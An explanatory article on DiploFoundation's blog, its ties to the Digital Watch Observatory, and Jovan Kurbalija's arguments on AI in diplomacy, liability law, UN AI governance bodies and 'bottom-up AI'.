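# DiploFoundation's blog on AI diplomacy and governance

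## What is DiploFoundation's blog, and how is it linked to the Digital Watch Observatory?

DiploFoundation (Diplo) is a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats and studies how digital technology, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), changes their work. The governments of Malta and Switzerland founded it in 2002, and it has offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation* describes its mission as giving small and developing states more power over their own futures. Its blog publishes signed essays by staff and associates, most prominently Jovan Kurbalija, the founding director. Diplo also runs the Digital Watch Observatory, a website that tracks news and negotiations in digital policy. The observatory has reported Kurbalija's blog posts as news, so readers who find his views there should know that Diplo runs both sites.

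### The foundation, its funders and its director

Diplo began as a small teaching unit on computing and diplomacy, which Kurbalija, a former diplomat trained in international law and information technology, set up in 1992 at Malta's Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies. Malta and Switzerland had also founded that academy together, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta*. The unit became an independent foundation ten years later. According to a Swiss government speech, *Digital Diplomacy*, this was the year before the first phase of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 at which governments negotiated common principles for the internet age.

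Training is still the core of the work. Most courses run online in groups of up to 30, and students and lecturers argue in comments attached to the course text. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 30 certificate courses for that year, including one on diplomatic law and a new one on AI prompting for diplomats, as well as a master's degree with the University of Malta. In another new course, the AI Apprenticeship, participants learn about AI by building their own application. Diplo reports more than 7,850 alumni. Over 800 Mexican diplomats have taken its courses since 2004.

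Much of Diplo's support comes from governments. Malta pays for scholarships for students from developing countries and maintenance of the learning platform. Swiss federal bodies support the Geneva work and a programme on digital development, and the European Union co-funds a four-year project to help civil society groups take part in internet governance. Germany's development agency GIZ, the US mission in Geneva and the Ford Foundation are also backers. Diplo's board has ties to the founding states, Switzerland and Malta. A former Swiss ambassador chairs it, and Malta's ambassador for digital affairs is a member. Kurbalija is the board's secretary.

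Kurbalija's career has followed the UN's debates about the internet. In 2004 and 2005 he sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance, which WSIS had asked to define "internet governance". From 2006 to 2010 he advised the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the yearly UN meeting on internet policy that WSIS created. The IGF is "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, civil society groups and technical experts take part alongside governments. Digital Watch's page *Jovan Kurbalija* also lists a committee seat at NETmundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance, and a textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, which has been translated into nine languages.

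His most senior UN post was in 2018 and 2019, at the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as co-chairs. Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill of India jointly led the small secretariat that supported the Panel's deliberations, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Biographies sometimes shorten this to the less exact "executive director of the Panel". He took leave from Diplo for the post, according to *Jovan Kurbalija*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF.

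### Blog, observatory and platform

The blog is on Diplo's main website and publishes opinion pieces under their writers' names. Diplo groups its posts on AI, along with policy briefs and reports, under humAInism, its project on AI and a new social contract. Besides Kurbalija, the contributors include Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, and Petru Dumitriu, a former Council of Europe ambassador and UN system inspector. Marília Maciel directs Diplo's work on digital trade and economic security, and Kurbalija has credited her with writing a good deal about how governments have come to treat technology trade as a security matter.

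The Digital Watch Observatory is more of a reference work that also publishes news. In 2024 its staff published more than 3,000 short updates, 48 weekly newsletters and ten monthly newsletters. The monthly newsletters appeared in English and French. Permanent pages cover over 50 policy topics and follow individual negotiations, such as those on the UN Global Digital Compact. The front page also offers longer analyses, on subjects including cybersecurity talks and yoga apps. Event pages include session reports, which Diplo produces with AI.

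Diplo counted 798,000 active users on the observatory in 2024, compared with 633,475 on its main website, so a summary on the observatory can reach many people who never open the blog. The annual report lists growth of 57% for both sites, but the observatory's growth is 77% when calculated from the report's own figures.

The observatory is formally a product of the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), which the Swiss foreign ministry and federal communications office started in 2014 to strengthen Geneva as a centre for digital policy. The GIP also briefs diplomats, with more than 60 briefings and consultations in 2024, and supports a circle of technology attachés at the missions in Geneva. But Diplo operates the platform and supplies its expertise and administration. Kurbalija heads both organisations, so observatory editors who write about his blog are writing about their own director's work.

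### The route of one post

In April 2025 Kurbalija published "Don't waste the crisis: How AI can help reinvent International Geneva", a blog post urging the city's UN bodies, diplomatic missions and NGOs to use AI to renew themselves during budget cuts. The Digital Watch Observatory turned it into a news item, *AI could be Geneva's lifeline in times of crisis*. The headline doesn't mention Kurbalija, but the second paragraph identifies him as Diplo's executive director and calls the post "thought-provoking". The rest of the item paraphrases the post.

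The item does not always mark where it is paraphrasing Kurbalija. Some sentences include "Kurbalija argues" or "Kurbalija proposes", but others present his views as fact, including the claim that Geneva's challenge is organisational and not technological. This makes it hard to tell the director's opinion from the observatory's own account. The item quotes nobody other than Kurbalija.

Diplo's summary of the post ends by inviting readers to learn more by asking "our Diplo chatbot". This may be the public AI assistant on Diplo's main website, which answers queries by guiding users to Diplo's own resources. If so, a reader who goes from the post to the summary and then to the chatbot is directed to more Diplo material.

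A later Digital Watch item, *Linguists find new purpose in the age of AI*, covers a follow-up post on translators and interpreters. It links that post to the earlier one as part of a series and ends with the same chatbot line. This time it names "Dr Jovan Kurbalija" without mentioning that he runs Diplo, so he looks like an outside expert to readers who do not know his name.

The text also appears outside Diplo's sites. *AI could be Geneva's lifeline in times of crisis* (2025), a copy on the technology company Hi-Network's site dated 14 April, repeats the first item word for word, including the invitation to ask "our" chatbot. A search could therefore return three pages that appear to support one another on AI and Geneva, though all three are based on one man's essay.

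The links between Diplo and Digital Watch go beyond blog posts. Digital Watch's *Kurbalija* summarises an interview that Jovan Kurbalija gave to the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, and Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI* reports on a Diplo event that he opened.

### How a session report comes about

Session reports are produced differently, with much more automation. Kurbalija's annual forecast, a webinar on 8 January 2026, is a good example. Internet Society's *Diplo 2026 Forecast* (2026) lists Su Sonia Herring, Diplo's digital media editor, as the moderator, so both speakers were Diplo staff.

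DiploAI, Diplo's in-house system, works from the recording. Its results on Digital Watch's event page *Predictions* (2026) include a transcript divided by speaker, a short summary with key points, and a longer prose report. The page then lists who argued what, where the speakers agreed or differed, which comments were "thought provoking", and what questions remain open.

The clearest example of the scheme for sorting arguments is on Digital Watch's *test marko*, a trial page that Diplo's staff left public with placeholder text still in it. The software gives each argument a label, a short explanation and any evidence it finds in the speaker's remarks. One entry for Kurbalija, from a panel on Geneva's future, is labelled "Need for adaptation". The explanation is that existing systems of diplomacy are going out of date, and the evidence is a comparison with New York, which was busy with the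 problems of horse-drawn carriages just before the car arrived. The format is useful to a diplomat who missed the meeting, but the table has no way to indicate that an analogy is weak evidence.

Digital Watch describes a "human-AI hybrid system" in which AI transcribes and summarises and humans provide "quality control", but it doesn't specify who does the checking or how closely. Diplo used the system at a special session of the UN Security Council and tested it at larger gatherings, including the UN General Assembly and the IGF in 2023. At one UN trade conference in 2024, Diplo produced more than 120 session reports along with personalised daily digests, and it seems unlikely that anyone corrected that much text line by line. The disclaimer under the January 2026 webinar is more modest, stating that DiploAI generates the material from recordings and that Diplo presents it "as-is, including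 potential errors".

The transcript renders ChatGPT as "ChargPT" and Anthropic's model Claude as "Anthropic Cloud". The prose report corrects the first error but repeats the second in a quotation. Kurbalija's estimate of the chipmaker Nvidia's market value appears as 4.6 billion, in a sentence that compares it with the combined GDP of Africa. The figure should be in trillions, though the mistake could be either his or the software's.

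Mistakes about who was speaking matter more. When the discussion turns from human rights to the economy, the transcript merges Herring's words with Kurbalija's, so Kurbalija seems to ask himself, by name, what he foresees. The list of notable comments further down correctly attributes the remark to Herring. The prose report also quotes Herring as agreeing that a security problem is "completely under the radar", but in the transcript the phrase is Kurbalija's. These mistakes do no harm in a webinar between colleagues, but attributing a quotation to the wrong delegation in a report from a negotiation could cause real trouble. Readers who want to quote from one of these reports should check the recording first.

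The software-generated analysis of the webinar also praises Kurbalija, calling his distinction between data and knowledge "profound" and crediting his comments with raising the level of the whole conversation. But it is more critical than the news items about his blog. It notes that the two speakers hardly disagreed and gives "insufficient diversity of viewpoints" as one possible reason.

### A neutral platform and its director's opinions

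The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) describes itself as "a neutral and inclusive space for digital policy debates". An entry on the observatory claims, without citing a survey or evaluation, that most global actors recognise the GIP as a place where different views can be heard. Diplo's annual report also calls the GIP neutral, and in the same passage lists "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere" among its achievements.

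Those two descriptions can both be true. Switzerland has long specialised in hosting other people's talks, and a host can have an interest in the talks taking place without favouring a side. That kind of neutrality is a commitment about who can attend and speak at events, and it gives an editor very little guidance on how to handle an essay by the head of the organisation.

Outside bodies have shown confidence in Diplo. The UN's Economic and Social Council gave it special consultative status in 2006, Finland's foreign ministry commissioned it to write a report on AI and diplomacy, and Mexico renewed its training agreement in December 2024. This reflects well on Diplo's teaching and research, but doesn't show whether its news pages are independent.

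The observatory presents these items like its ordinary news, in a feed where readers reasonably assume that somebody picked each story because it mattered to digital policy. That assumption is shaky when the story is the director's latest post, and readers can't rely on "thought-provoking" as a judgement of it. Research institutes routinely publicise their directors' articles, and nobody is hiding the connection, since the item on "Don't waste the crisis" gives Kurbalija's job title. A label such as "from Diplo's blog" would fix most of the problem.

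Until then, it is sensible to count a post and the observatory's item about it as one source. The item is good evidence of what Kurbalija argued, but not that anyone else found it convincing. Readers can, however, check the observatory's pages on treaties, meetings and dates against UN documents.

At the panel on Geneva's future, Kurbalija complained that Geneva's institutions seldom link to one another. He described a Diplo study of about 120 million links on the websites of International Geneva, in which fewer than one in 200 led to another Geneva institution. He called the result shocking but said Diplo did relatively well.

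## What does the blog argue about AI in diplomacy and at the UN?

On the blog, Jovan Kurbalija argues that AI will take over much of diplomacy's paperwork, and that Geneva's international organisations should use it to reform themselves while money is short. He wants courts to apply existing law to AI companies before governments write new rules. He supports the UN's work on AI, but in January 2026 he predicted that the year's many meetings would do little to protect ordinary citizens.

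### Less paperwork, more negotiation

The budget cuts that prompted "Don't waste the crisis" extended beyond Geneva. The UN's reform plan, UN80, came with a call to cut 6,000 jobs, roughly a fifth of the Secretariat, according to Devex's *UN80*. The plan also includes a review that uses AI to find redundant tasks.

According to Digital Watch's summary, Kurbalija advises retraining staff to work with AI and using AI to preserve the knowledge scattered among the institutions. He would start small, with short lessons, apprenticeships and "AI sandboxes", where staff can try out tools at their own pace. He expects AI to cut red tape, reduce the administrative load on NGOs and flatten hierarchies. A Geneva AI Fund would pay for apprenticeships, ethical projects and local initiatives.

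Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva*, a February 2026 blog post reprinted on the website of the trade partnership eTrade for all, adds a reason to hurry, citing how much unwritten knowledge the US government lost when its DOGE initiative dismissed officials in a rush.

In the follow-up post on Geneva's more than a thousand translators and interpreters, Kurbalija argues that AI is good at syntax, the patterns of language, but much weaker at meaning. He therefore advises linguists to learn the tools, work with developers, and specialise where human judgement matters most, such as in law and diplomacy. Digital Watch describes the outlook as a "renaissance" for the profession. The advice is sensible, but the optimism depends on a weakness Kurbalija saw in the models of early 2025. Even if he is right about meaning, a translation department could give its best people more interesting work and still employ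 fewer people overall.

In his January 2026 forecast webinar, he argued more broadly that diplomacy is a text-based profession, in which even a chat in a UN corridor ends in a cable to the capital. If AI writes the cables, he said, diplomats can go back to persuading people and finding compromises. He expects "the end of bureaucratic diplomacy", which he called bad news for diplomacy as it is now but good news for "real diplomacy".

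The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* lists speechwriting, sorting consular emails and analysing videos of Security Council debates among AI's current uses. It predicts that AI will probably not replace the human core of diplomatic work in the short term. Singapore's foreign minister has a tool that turns speeches and transcripts into a searchable database. Business Standard (2026) quotes his warning that "you cannot delegate accountability".

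It's less clear that the saved time will go to negotiation. A ministry under budget pressure could just as easily cut the post. AI also makes text easy to produce, so diplomats may have more of it to read. In the same webinar, Kurbalija said he had recently received a 120-page policy document on AI whose authors had forgotten to delete their prompts. He complained that a diplomat would still have to read it in case page 56 contained something dangerous for their country.

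### What evidence is there for the promised gains?

Most of the evidence comes from Diplo's own work. Digital Watch reported from a Diplo event on international organisations that Diplo's staff had annotated half a million UN documents to build AI tools that handle the subject better than a generic model. Diplo also points to its AI-assisted session reports and to the more than 100 people who took its AI Apprenticeship over 18 months. These examples show that a small organisation can build useful tools on a modest budget, but they don't include measurements of hours saved or mistakes made, or a comparison with a similar office that didn't adopt such tools.

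The figures for how many links on Geneva-based websites lead to another Geneva organisation are inconsistent. The share given at the event was 3%, at least six times the figure Kurbalija gave at the panel on Geneva's future.

Diplo has a commercial interest here too, because it sells the kind of training it recommends. The Geneva AI Fund would support apprenticeships, and Diplo's main AI course is called the AI Apprenticeship. Another post, on how to train diplomats for the AI era, ends with an invitation to join Diplo's AI Campus. The advice may still be right, and people who teach a subject usually do think others should learn it. But an organisation deciding whether to spend scarce money on this training should ask for independent evidence of its results.

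Diplo is realistic about how long adoption takes. Kurbalija told the event that setting up a basic tool takes minutes but fitting AI into an institution can take a year or more, and the speakers warned against consultants who sell it as a plug-in. They also blamed committees and approval chains for stalling simple projects. This is a problem for the plan, because AI is supposed to reduce the bureaucracy that is the main thing holding up its adoption.

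### Hammurabi's builder and the AI company

In *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (2025), a Modern Diplomacy op-ed timed for that February's AI summit in Paris, Kurbalija argues that law regulates relations among people, not their tools. He points to King Hammurabi of Babylon, who nearly 4,000 years ago held builders responsible for houses that collapsed and killed their owners. He also cites the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, who joked in 1996 that there was no "law of the horse" and so no need for a special law of the internet. Kurbalija thinks the same goes for AI, since libel law applies if an algorithm defames someone, and the manufacturer is liable for a faulty product if a self-driving car malfunctions.

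He pictures AI regulation as a pyramid. Hardware and algorithms are at the bottom, and he would not regulate them because they are too remote from AI's effects on society. Data is in the middle, where privacy and copyright law already apply. AI's effects on the public, such as discrimination in hiring, are at the top, and he would address them through consumer, anti-discrimination and tort law.

Kurbalija does allow exceptions. Digital Watch's *Ancient history can bring clarity to AI regulation and digital diplomacy* mentions new rules for clear legal gaps, citing cybercrime and data protection as precedents from the internet era. This concession is larger than it seems, since one of the "robust tools" he wants to enforce is the GDPR, the EU data protection law that legislators had to write because older law was not enough.

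He mainly criticises Section 230, a 1996 US provision that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Digital Watch's *How early internet choices shaped today’s AI* summarises a 2026 post in which he argues that AI companies now benefit from the same logic. That protection is fair for a website hosting a deepfake that somebody else made, but the maker of a chatbot that accuses a real person of an invented crime has a much weaker claim to it, because the chatbot produced the words itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025) plainly rejects the view that AI is free from liability unless legislators step in.

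Recent court cases partly support Kurbalija. In March 2026, Digital Watch (2026) reported that two US juries had found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to minors, in cases that extended to the design of the platforms. So courts can apply old law to new products, as he says. But they did so while Section 230 was still in force, which suggests that the provision is less of an obstacle than he thinks.

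His principle works well for a self-driving car that brakes too late because of a software fault. One company, in much the same position as Hammurabi's builder, designed the car, sold it and controls its updates, so the injured person knows whom to sue.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is open. Diplo praises the Swiss language model Apertus because its makers released both the training data and the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But a programmer could download Apertus and remove its safeguards, a start-up in another country could build the altered version into a health chatbot, and a user could be badly hurt after following its advice. Kurbalija holds "those who develop, deploy, and benefit from AI" responsible, which covers nearly everyone in the chain but doesn't settle what each is responsible for.

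The start-up is the obvious defendant, but it may have no money, and may not have known what the programmer removed. The programmer may be anonymous. Apertus's makers are easy to find, but they gave the model away and cannot recall the copies. A court would have to decide whether they should have foreseen the change, and whether the bad advice came from the change or from the original training. Some victims will get nothing if courts usually decide that the original developers don't have to pay. But if courts usually make them pay, few people will release open models, and Kurbalija's hopes for small, locally controlled AI depend on such models.

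An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that negligence and product liability in English law can adapt to generative AI, and that the difficulty is in allocating liability. It suggests that Britain might consider the approach in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats a business as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control. That rule would help with part of the Apertus case, but the EU had to pass new legislation to create it.

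### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

Kurbalija also prefers existing rules at the international level. In the February 2026 post, Diplo expects AI governance to be mostly a matter of applying countries' existing rules, amended where necessary. The UN's two new AI bodies fit that view fairly well, because neither has the power to make rules.

UN members agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution passed without a vote in August 2025, sets out the details. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. At most two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but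 non-prescriptive", so it can describe dangers but can't tell governments how to respond. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to the United Nations (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, chair it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society groups take part, and military AI is off the agenda. The outcome is a summary by the two co-chairs. Governments don't have to agree on anything until the second Dialogue, in 2027. Its co-chairs will consult them on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

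The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. (CADE is a civil society project that Diplo leads.) The panel presented a preliminary report and warned that governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Participants then discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights.

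In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter describes a key demand that humans keep the final decision in areas such as policing and healthcare. Participants also worried that there were too many AI forums and called for a "dialogue of dialogues" to connect them. The US government rejected the whole process. Nine days after the session, China founded WAICO, a rival organisation in Shanghai with 29 signatories and no formal role for non-state groups.

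Diplo covered all this mainly as a service to people following the talks. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported on the co-chairs' press briefing, and its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) explained the programme and who could attend. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which has the same text, lists reports for eleven sessions. The February blog post advised the panel to learn from the UN's climate science panel, which is based in Geneva and has long worked between scientists and diplomats.

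The Digital Watch observatory's most opinionated piece, *Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit*, gave the Dialogue "far more weight than a ceremonial UN gathering" and welcomed its overlap with a technology fair and a development forum. It included very little about what the Dialogue could decide.

Outside analysts were more interested in that question. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new bodies a "symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless", lacking secure funding and caught between the US and China. After the session, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepted that the Dialogue cannot bind either power and looked for work that other countries could do without them. One option, which Costa Rica proposed in Geneva, is "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This could mean shared terms,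 comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents, so a company could show it complies with several countries' rules without paying for separate certification in each.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, credit the organisers with real openness because more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they argue that participants seldom named the companies and governments behind the harms they discussed, and that researchers and civil society groups had documented most of these harms long before. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

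That is close to Kurbalija's complaint that the world has rules but lacks the will to apply them, though he relies on courts, while Aneja and Gupta want the UN to set firmer obligations. Chatham House's programme is the more achievable of the two because it doesn't need consent from the United States or China. But it would also do less about the companies that build the most powerful systems, most of which are in those two countries.

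### Was Kurbalija right about 2026?

In the January webinar, Kurbalija forecast "many events, discussions, but ultimately we won't be advancing". He judged progress by whether governments and diplomats can protect people's digital interests. His example was a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube and lost his channel. YouTube ignored him and his government couldn't help. Kurbalija said almost no government could have, apart from the American and Chinese ones.

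By this test, the observatory's director was right about the UN, and his scepticism has proved more accurate than the observatory's enthusiastic preview. The Global Dialogue was a large event with much discussion, and it gave people like the Serbian YouTuber nowhere to complain. This was easy to predict, though, because the resolution of August 2025 required only a discussion and a summary from the first session.

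Outside the UN, his forecast was too gloomy. The American verdicts against Meta and YouTube came two months after the webinar. In Europe, DENIC reported that the Commission's AI Office took on enforcement of the EU's AI Act in August, with rules that users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes must be labelled. These protections are modest, but citizens benefit from them.

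The US-China talks of autumn 2026 are harder to judge. In September the two countries announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The incident channel is the firmer result. If it works, it could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. That would be a real advance, though not the kind Kurbalija was asking about.

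## What is Kurbalija's humanist approach to AI?

Jovan Kurbalija judges AI by whether it protects people's lives and dignity and helps them realise their potential. He believes that AI companies are taking control of human knowledge and that people can keep control of it by building small AI systems of their own. He also wants a new right to be "humanly imperfect", so that nobody has to match a machine's efficiency. These ideas grew out of humAInism, a project from 2019 that planned to use AI to draft a new social contract.

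### A social contract drafted with AI

In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement that justifies a government's power over its citizens. In Kurbalija's version, people pay taxes and serve in the army, and in return the government protects their lives and interests. He thinks governments are failing to provide this protection in the digital world.

Kurbalija presented humAInism at the IGF on 27 November 2019. Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019) describes two pillars. Under the first, AI would help people handle the complexity of AI policy, but humans would make the final decisions. Under the second, the project would feed AI as much human knowledge as possible and see what guidelines or "new social contract" it suggested.

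Technology companies would spend about six months feeding texts into neural networks, the pattern-learning programs behind today's AI, and social scientists would then discuss the results. Because many cultures pass on knowledge by word of mouth, partners would also write down oral traditions. The audience asked how the project could choose its material objectively. Kurbalija replied that universal objectivity is impossible, and promised transparency and explainability instead. He ended by asking everyone to suggest three books to feed into the machine.

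This reply was honest but incomplete. A published reading list would let critics see, for example, that European philosophers outnumbered African ones, but it wouldn't establish the right balance. Somebody would have to decide that before the AI wrote anything, so much of the political argument would be about the reading list.

The project doesn't seem to have produced its AI-written social contract. An unofficial copy of Diplo's humAInism site from February 2026 shows a portal for AI news, blog posts and videos, four of them titled "Define humAInism", but no such contract. The technology is no longer the obstacle, since any current chatbot can draft one in a minute. The project has made more progress on its first pillar, as Diplo's session reports and document tools roughly match its description.

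A chatbot can't consent on anyone's behalf, though. AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020) had ten named signatories, including the former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They hardly represent humanity, but readers at least know who made the proposal and can argue with them.

Petru Dumitriu, a former ambassador who writes for Diplo's blog, called the project wise but wanted to redefine the human condition before starting on a contract. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*, a blog post reprinted on Issuu, he worried about what happens to people who no longer need to learn languages, memorise anything or find their own way. He had once noticed someone using GPS to find the toilets in an airport. He also feared a divide between a minority of coders who would still use their minds and a majority of users who would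 not.

The worry about lost skills is still relevant. Kurbalija made the same complaint in his January 2026 forecast webinar, about students who let ChatGPT write their essays. But he also pointed out there that programmers were among the first to see AI automate their own jobs, so the prediction about coders has not held up well.

### Who owns what AI learns?

By 2023 Kurbalija was writing more about ownership. In his Al Jazeera op-ed *The case for bottom-up AI*, he argued that the questions people ask a chatbot reveal how they think, and that companies can extract and sell those patterns. He warned of "knowledge slavery", in which corporate or government monopolies control people's access to their own knowledge.

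In the January webinar, he put this as a contrast between data and knowledge. Data is "just ingredients", he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript. His example was an automatic summariser in an online meeting, which takes in not only the facts participants mention but also their insights, reflections and "some possible wisdom".

The distinction is useful because the law protects the two differently. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and copyright covers the wording of a text but not its ideas. Suppose a veteran negotiator spends a month asking a chatbot how to break a deadlock over fishing rights, and corrects its suggestions as she goes. Neither law gives her much of a claim to the method the chatbot's company could learn from her corrections. Scott Timcke reaches a similar conclusion from Marxist economics in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, arguing that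 AI allows knowledge to be separated from the people who have it and turned into infrastructure that earns rent for its owners.

"Captured" is still slightly misleading, because the negotiator knows everything she knew before. But she may lose any credit for her skill, and her advantage too if others can rent the same skill for a monthly fee. The risk also depends on her contract. Kurbalija doesn't mention that business versions of chatbots usually come with a promise not to train on customers' material.

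Kurbalija offers a practical way for AI to credit its sources. At an IGF workshop in December 2024, he demonstrated a Diplo chatbot that answered questions about the conference and listed the speakers and passages behind each answer. Digital Watch's *WS #78 Intelligent machines and society* (2024) records his claim that OpenAI and Google could do the same and have no technical excuse for not doing so. That is true for systems like Diplo's, which look up passages in a collection and give them to a model to summarise. Crediting sources is much harder for what a model absorbed in training, when billions of texts each slightly adjusted the numbers inside it. Diplo's chatbot can show which speaker it relied on for a view about AI governance, but it can't identify whose writing the underlying model learned to form sentences from.

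### From feudalism to "techno-slavery"

When the webinar's moderator asked about "techno-feudalism", the idea that platforms rule their users as lords ruled peasants, Kurbalija warned of something worse, "techno-slavery". He said that even peasants had some agency, while slavery means having no right to choose and no respect for one's dignity. He didn't want to be alarmist, he said, but people could end up in that position by handing all their knowledge to large systems.

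The comparison to slavery is hard to defend if it is about force, because a chatbot user can close the window, while most of the roughly 60 million people Kurbalija counted as living in slavery today cannot leave. It works better as a point about dependence. The Ethics Centre's *We are turning into subscription slaves* makes the related argument that platforms use arbitrary power to shape what people want, and that the best slave is one who doesn't notice the chains. On that view, people can be unfree even if they have no complaints, because another party could change the terms at will. An official who can no longer draft a brief without one company's model is in a somewhat similar position.

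Kurbalija's own forecast counts against the monopoly part of the argument. In the same webinar he said that AI is becoming a commodity, with thousands of language models available, and customers with that much choice are hard to enslave. He also expected big companies to absorb the smaller ones, which would reduce that choice. A commodity and a monopoly call for different policies, but he doesn't say which he thinks is more likely.

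### A right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija told the 2024 workshop that he had spent three to five years arguing for a right to be imperfect. He said people at the Human Rights Council had looked at him as if he came from another planet, and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) had turned down a workshop on the idea. He offered to bet that the IGF would hold such a workshop within five years.

His long list includes the right to be lazy, to make mistakes, to disconnect, to be anonymous, to refuse biological "hacking" and "to be employed over machines". He reasons that a civilisation built around efficiency has made such rights unthinkable, although people often had their best ideas when idle. His examples are the ancient Greeks, who walked in parks and invented philosophy, and the British elite, who had time to invent sports. He admits that other people were doing the British elite's work.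 The same was true in Greece, where many of those people were slaves, so the examples are a better argument for sharing leisure fairly than for laziness.

In 2026 he gave the right a firmer basis in three things he thinks define humans: protection of life, protection of dignity, and the realisation of potential. He complained that AI conferences repeat "ethics, bias, ethics, bias" and ignore rights of this kind.

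The right would affect how employers measure work. A call centre, for example, might use AI to score every conversation and base its targets on the speed of its chatbot. Under Kurbalija's right, managers would have to set a pace that a person can sustain, allow for ordinary mistakes, and have a human review any dismissal. The right couldn't excuse every mistake, since a pharmacist who misreads a dose harms somebody else. The right to be employed over machines would be far more expensive. If it were enforceable, the call centre might have to keep staff it could replace at a tenth of the cost, and Kurbalija doesn't explain who would pay.

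The right is harder to apply in schools. It would protect a pupil who hands in her own clumsy essay from being marked against a classmate's AI-polished one. It might also rule out software that monitors whether children are paying attention. But a pupil who lets ChatGPT write the essay could claim the right to be lazy, and Kurbalija plainly doesn't want that. His third foundation resolves this, because a school that cares about a child's potential has to insist on some effort. So laziness is worth protecting only when it leaves people room to develop, which is a narrower right than the one he lists.

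Existing law covers much of what Kurbalija proposes. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rest and leisure, and directs education towards "the full development of the human personality". France has had a right to disconnect from work since 2017. The EU's data protection law limits fully automated decisions about people, and its AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. However, the right to work has never guaranteed anyone a particular job, let alone priority over a machine. The new parts of the proposal are therefore this priority for humans and a general protection against being measured by a machine's standard. Legislators could fairly easily add that protection to labour law, as a limit on how employers set targets.

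Kurbalija's colleague Sorina Teleanu gave him a good example of the value of doing things the slow way. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, he suggested using AI to turn her slides on the negotiations into a book. She instead wrote the 200-page book herself in 47 days, and he told the workshop that he had lost the battle.

### Bottom-up AI and the apprenticeship

Kurbalija's practical remedy is "bottom-up AI", meaning small systems that people and institutions build and control themselves. In the 2023 op-ed he based it on open-source models and good data. He relied for the point about models on a leaked Google document, which warned that open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. To illustrate the point about data, he described how Diplo's staff annotate texts digitally as they teach and do research, much as they once used yellow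 markers, and how these notes gradually improve the organisation's AI. He thought the main barrier was people's habit of guarding what they know.

By 2026 he expected small models to run on institutions' servers and perhaps on phones. He said it matters whether the AI on a phone sends data to a central system, as most fitness trackers do, or stays under its owner's control. He also thought poorer countries might gain from starting late, since they could skip the race to build giant models and spend on schools and on preserving local knowledge and skills. Digital Watch's *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance* summarises an interview with the Chinese newspaper Global Times in which he called the spread of open models from companies such as DeepSeek a "historic development".

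Kurbalija supports his case for small models with an analysis of his own writing, which he did over Christmas. He found that he used three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, and he asked why he would need an enormous AI when a small one could extend his thinking. But the size of a person's vocabulary is a poor measure of the help they need. A diplomat with a modest vocabulary may still have to understand a fisheries treaty, a virus and a Korean court ruling in one week, and an assistant is most useful when it gives her information she doesn't have.

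For organisations that can't build their own AI, Kurbalija falls back on interoperability, common standards that would let them move their instructions, data and customised tools from one company's model to another's. He wants to avoid a repeat of social media, where people who left a platform had to leave everything behind. Diplo is committed to local AI but evidently finds it hard to do without other people's systems. Its own tools work with one another, but Kurbalija said it can't impose standards on OpenAI or Anthropic. Although he told the IGF in 2024 that everything Diplo used was open source, he later estimated that it has close to 500 software connections of the kind that link organisations to outside AI services, and called them "a huge vulnerability".

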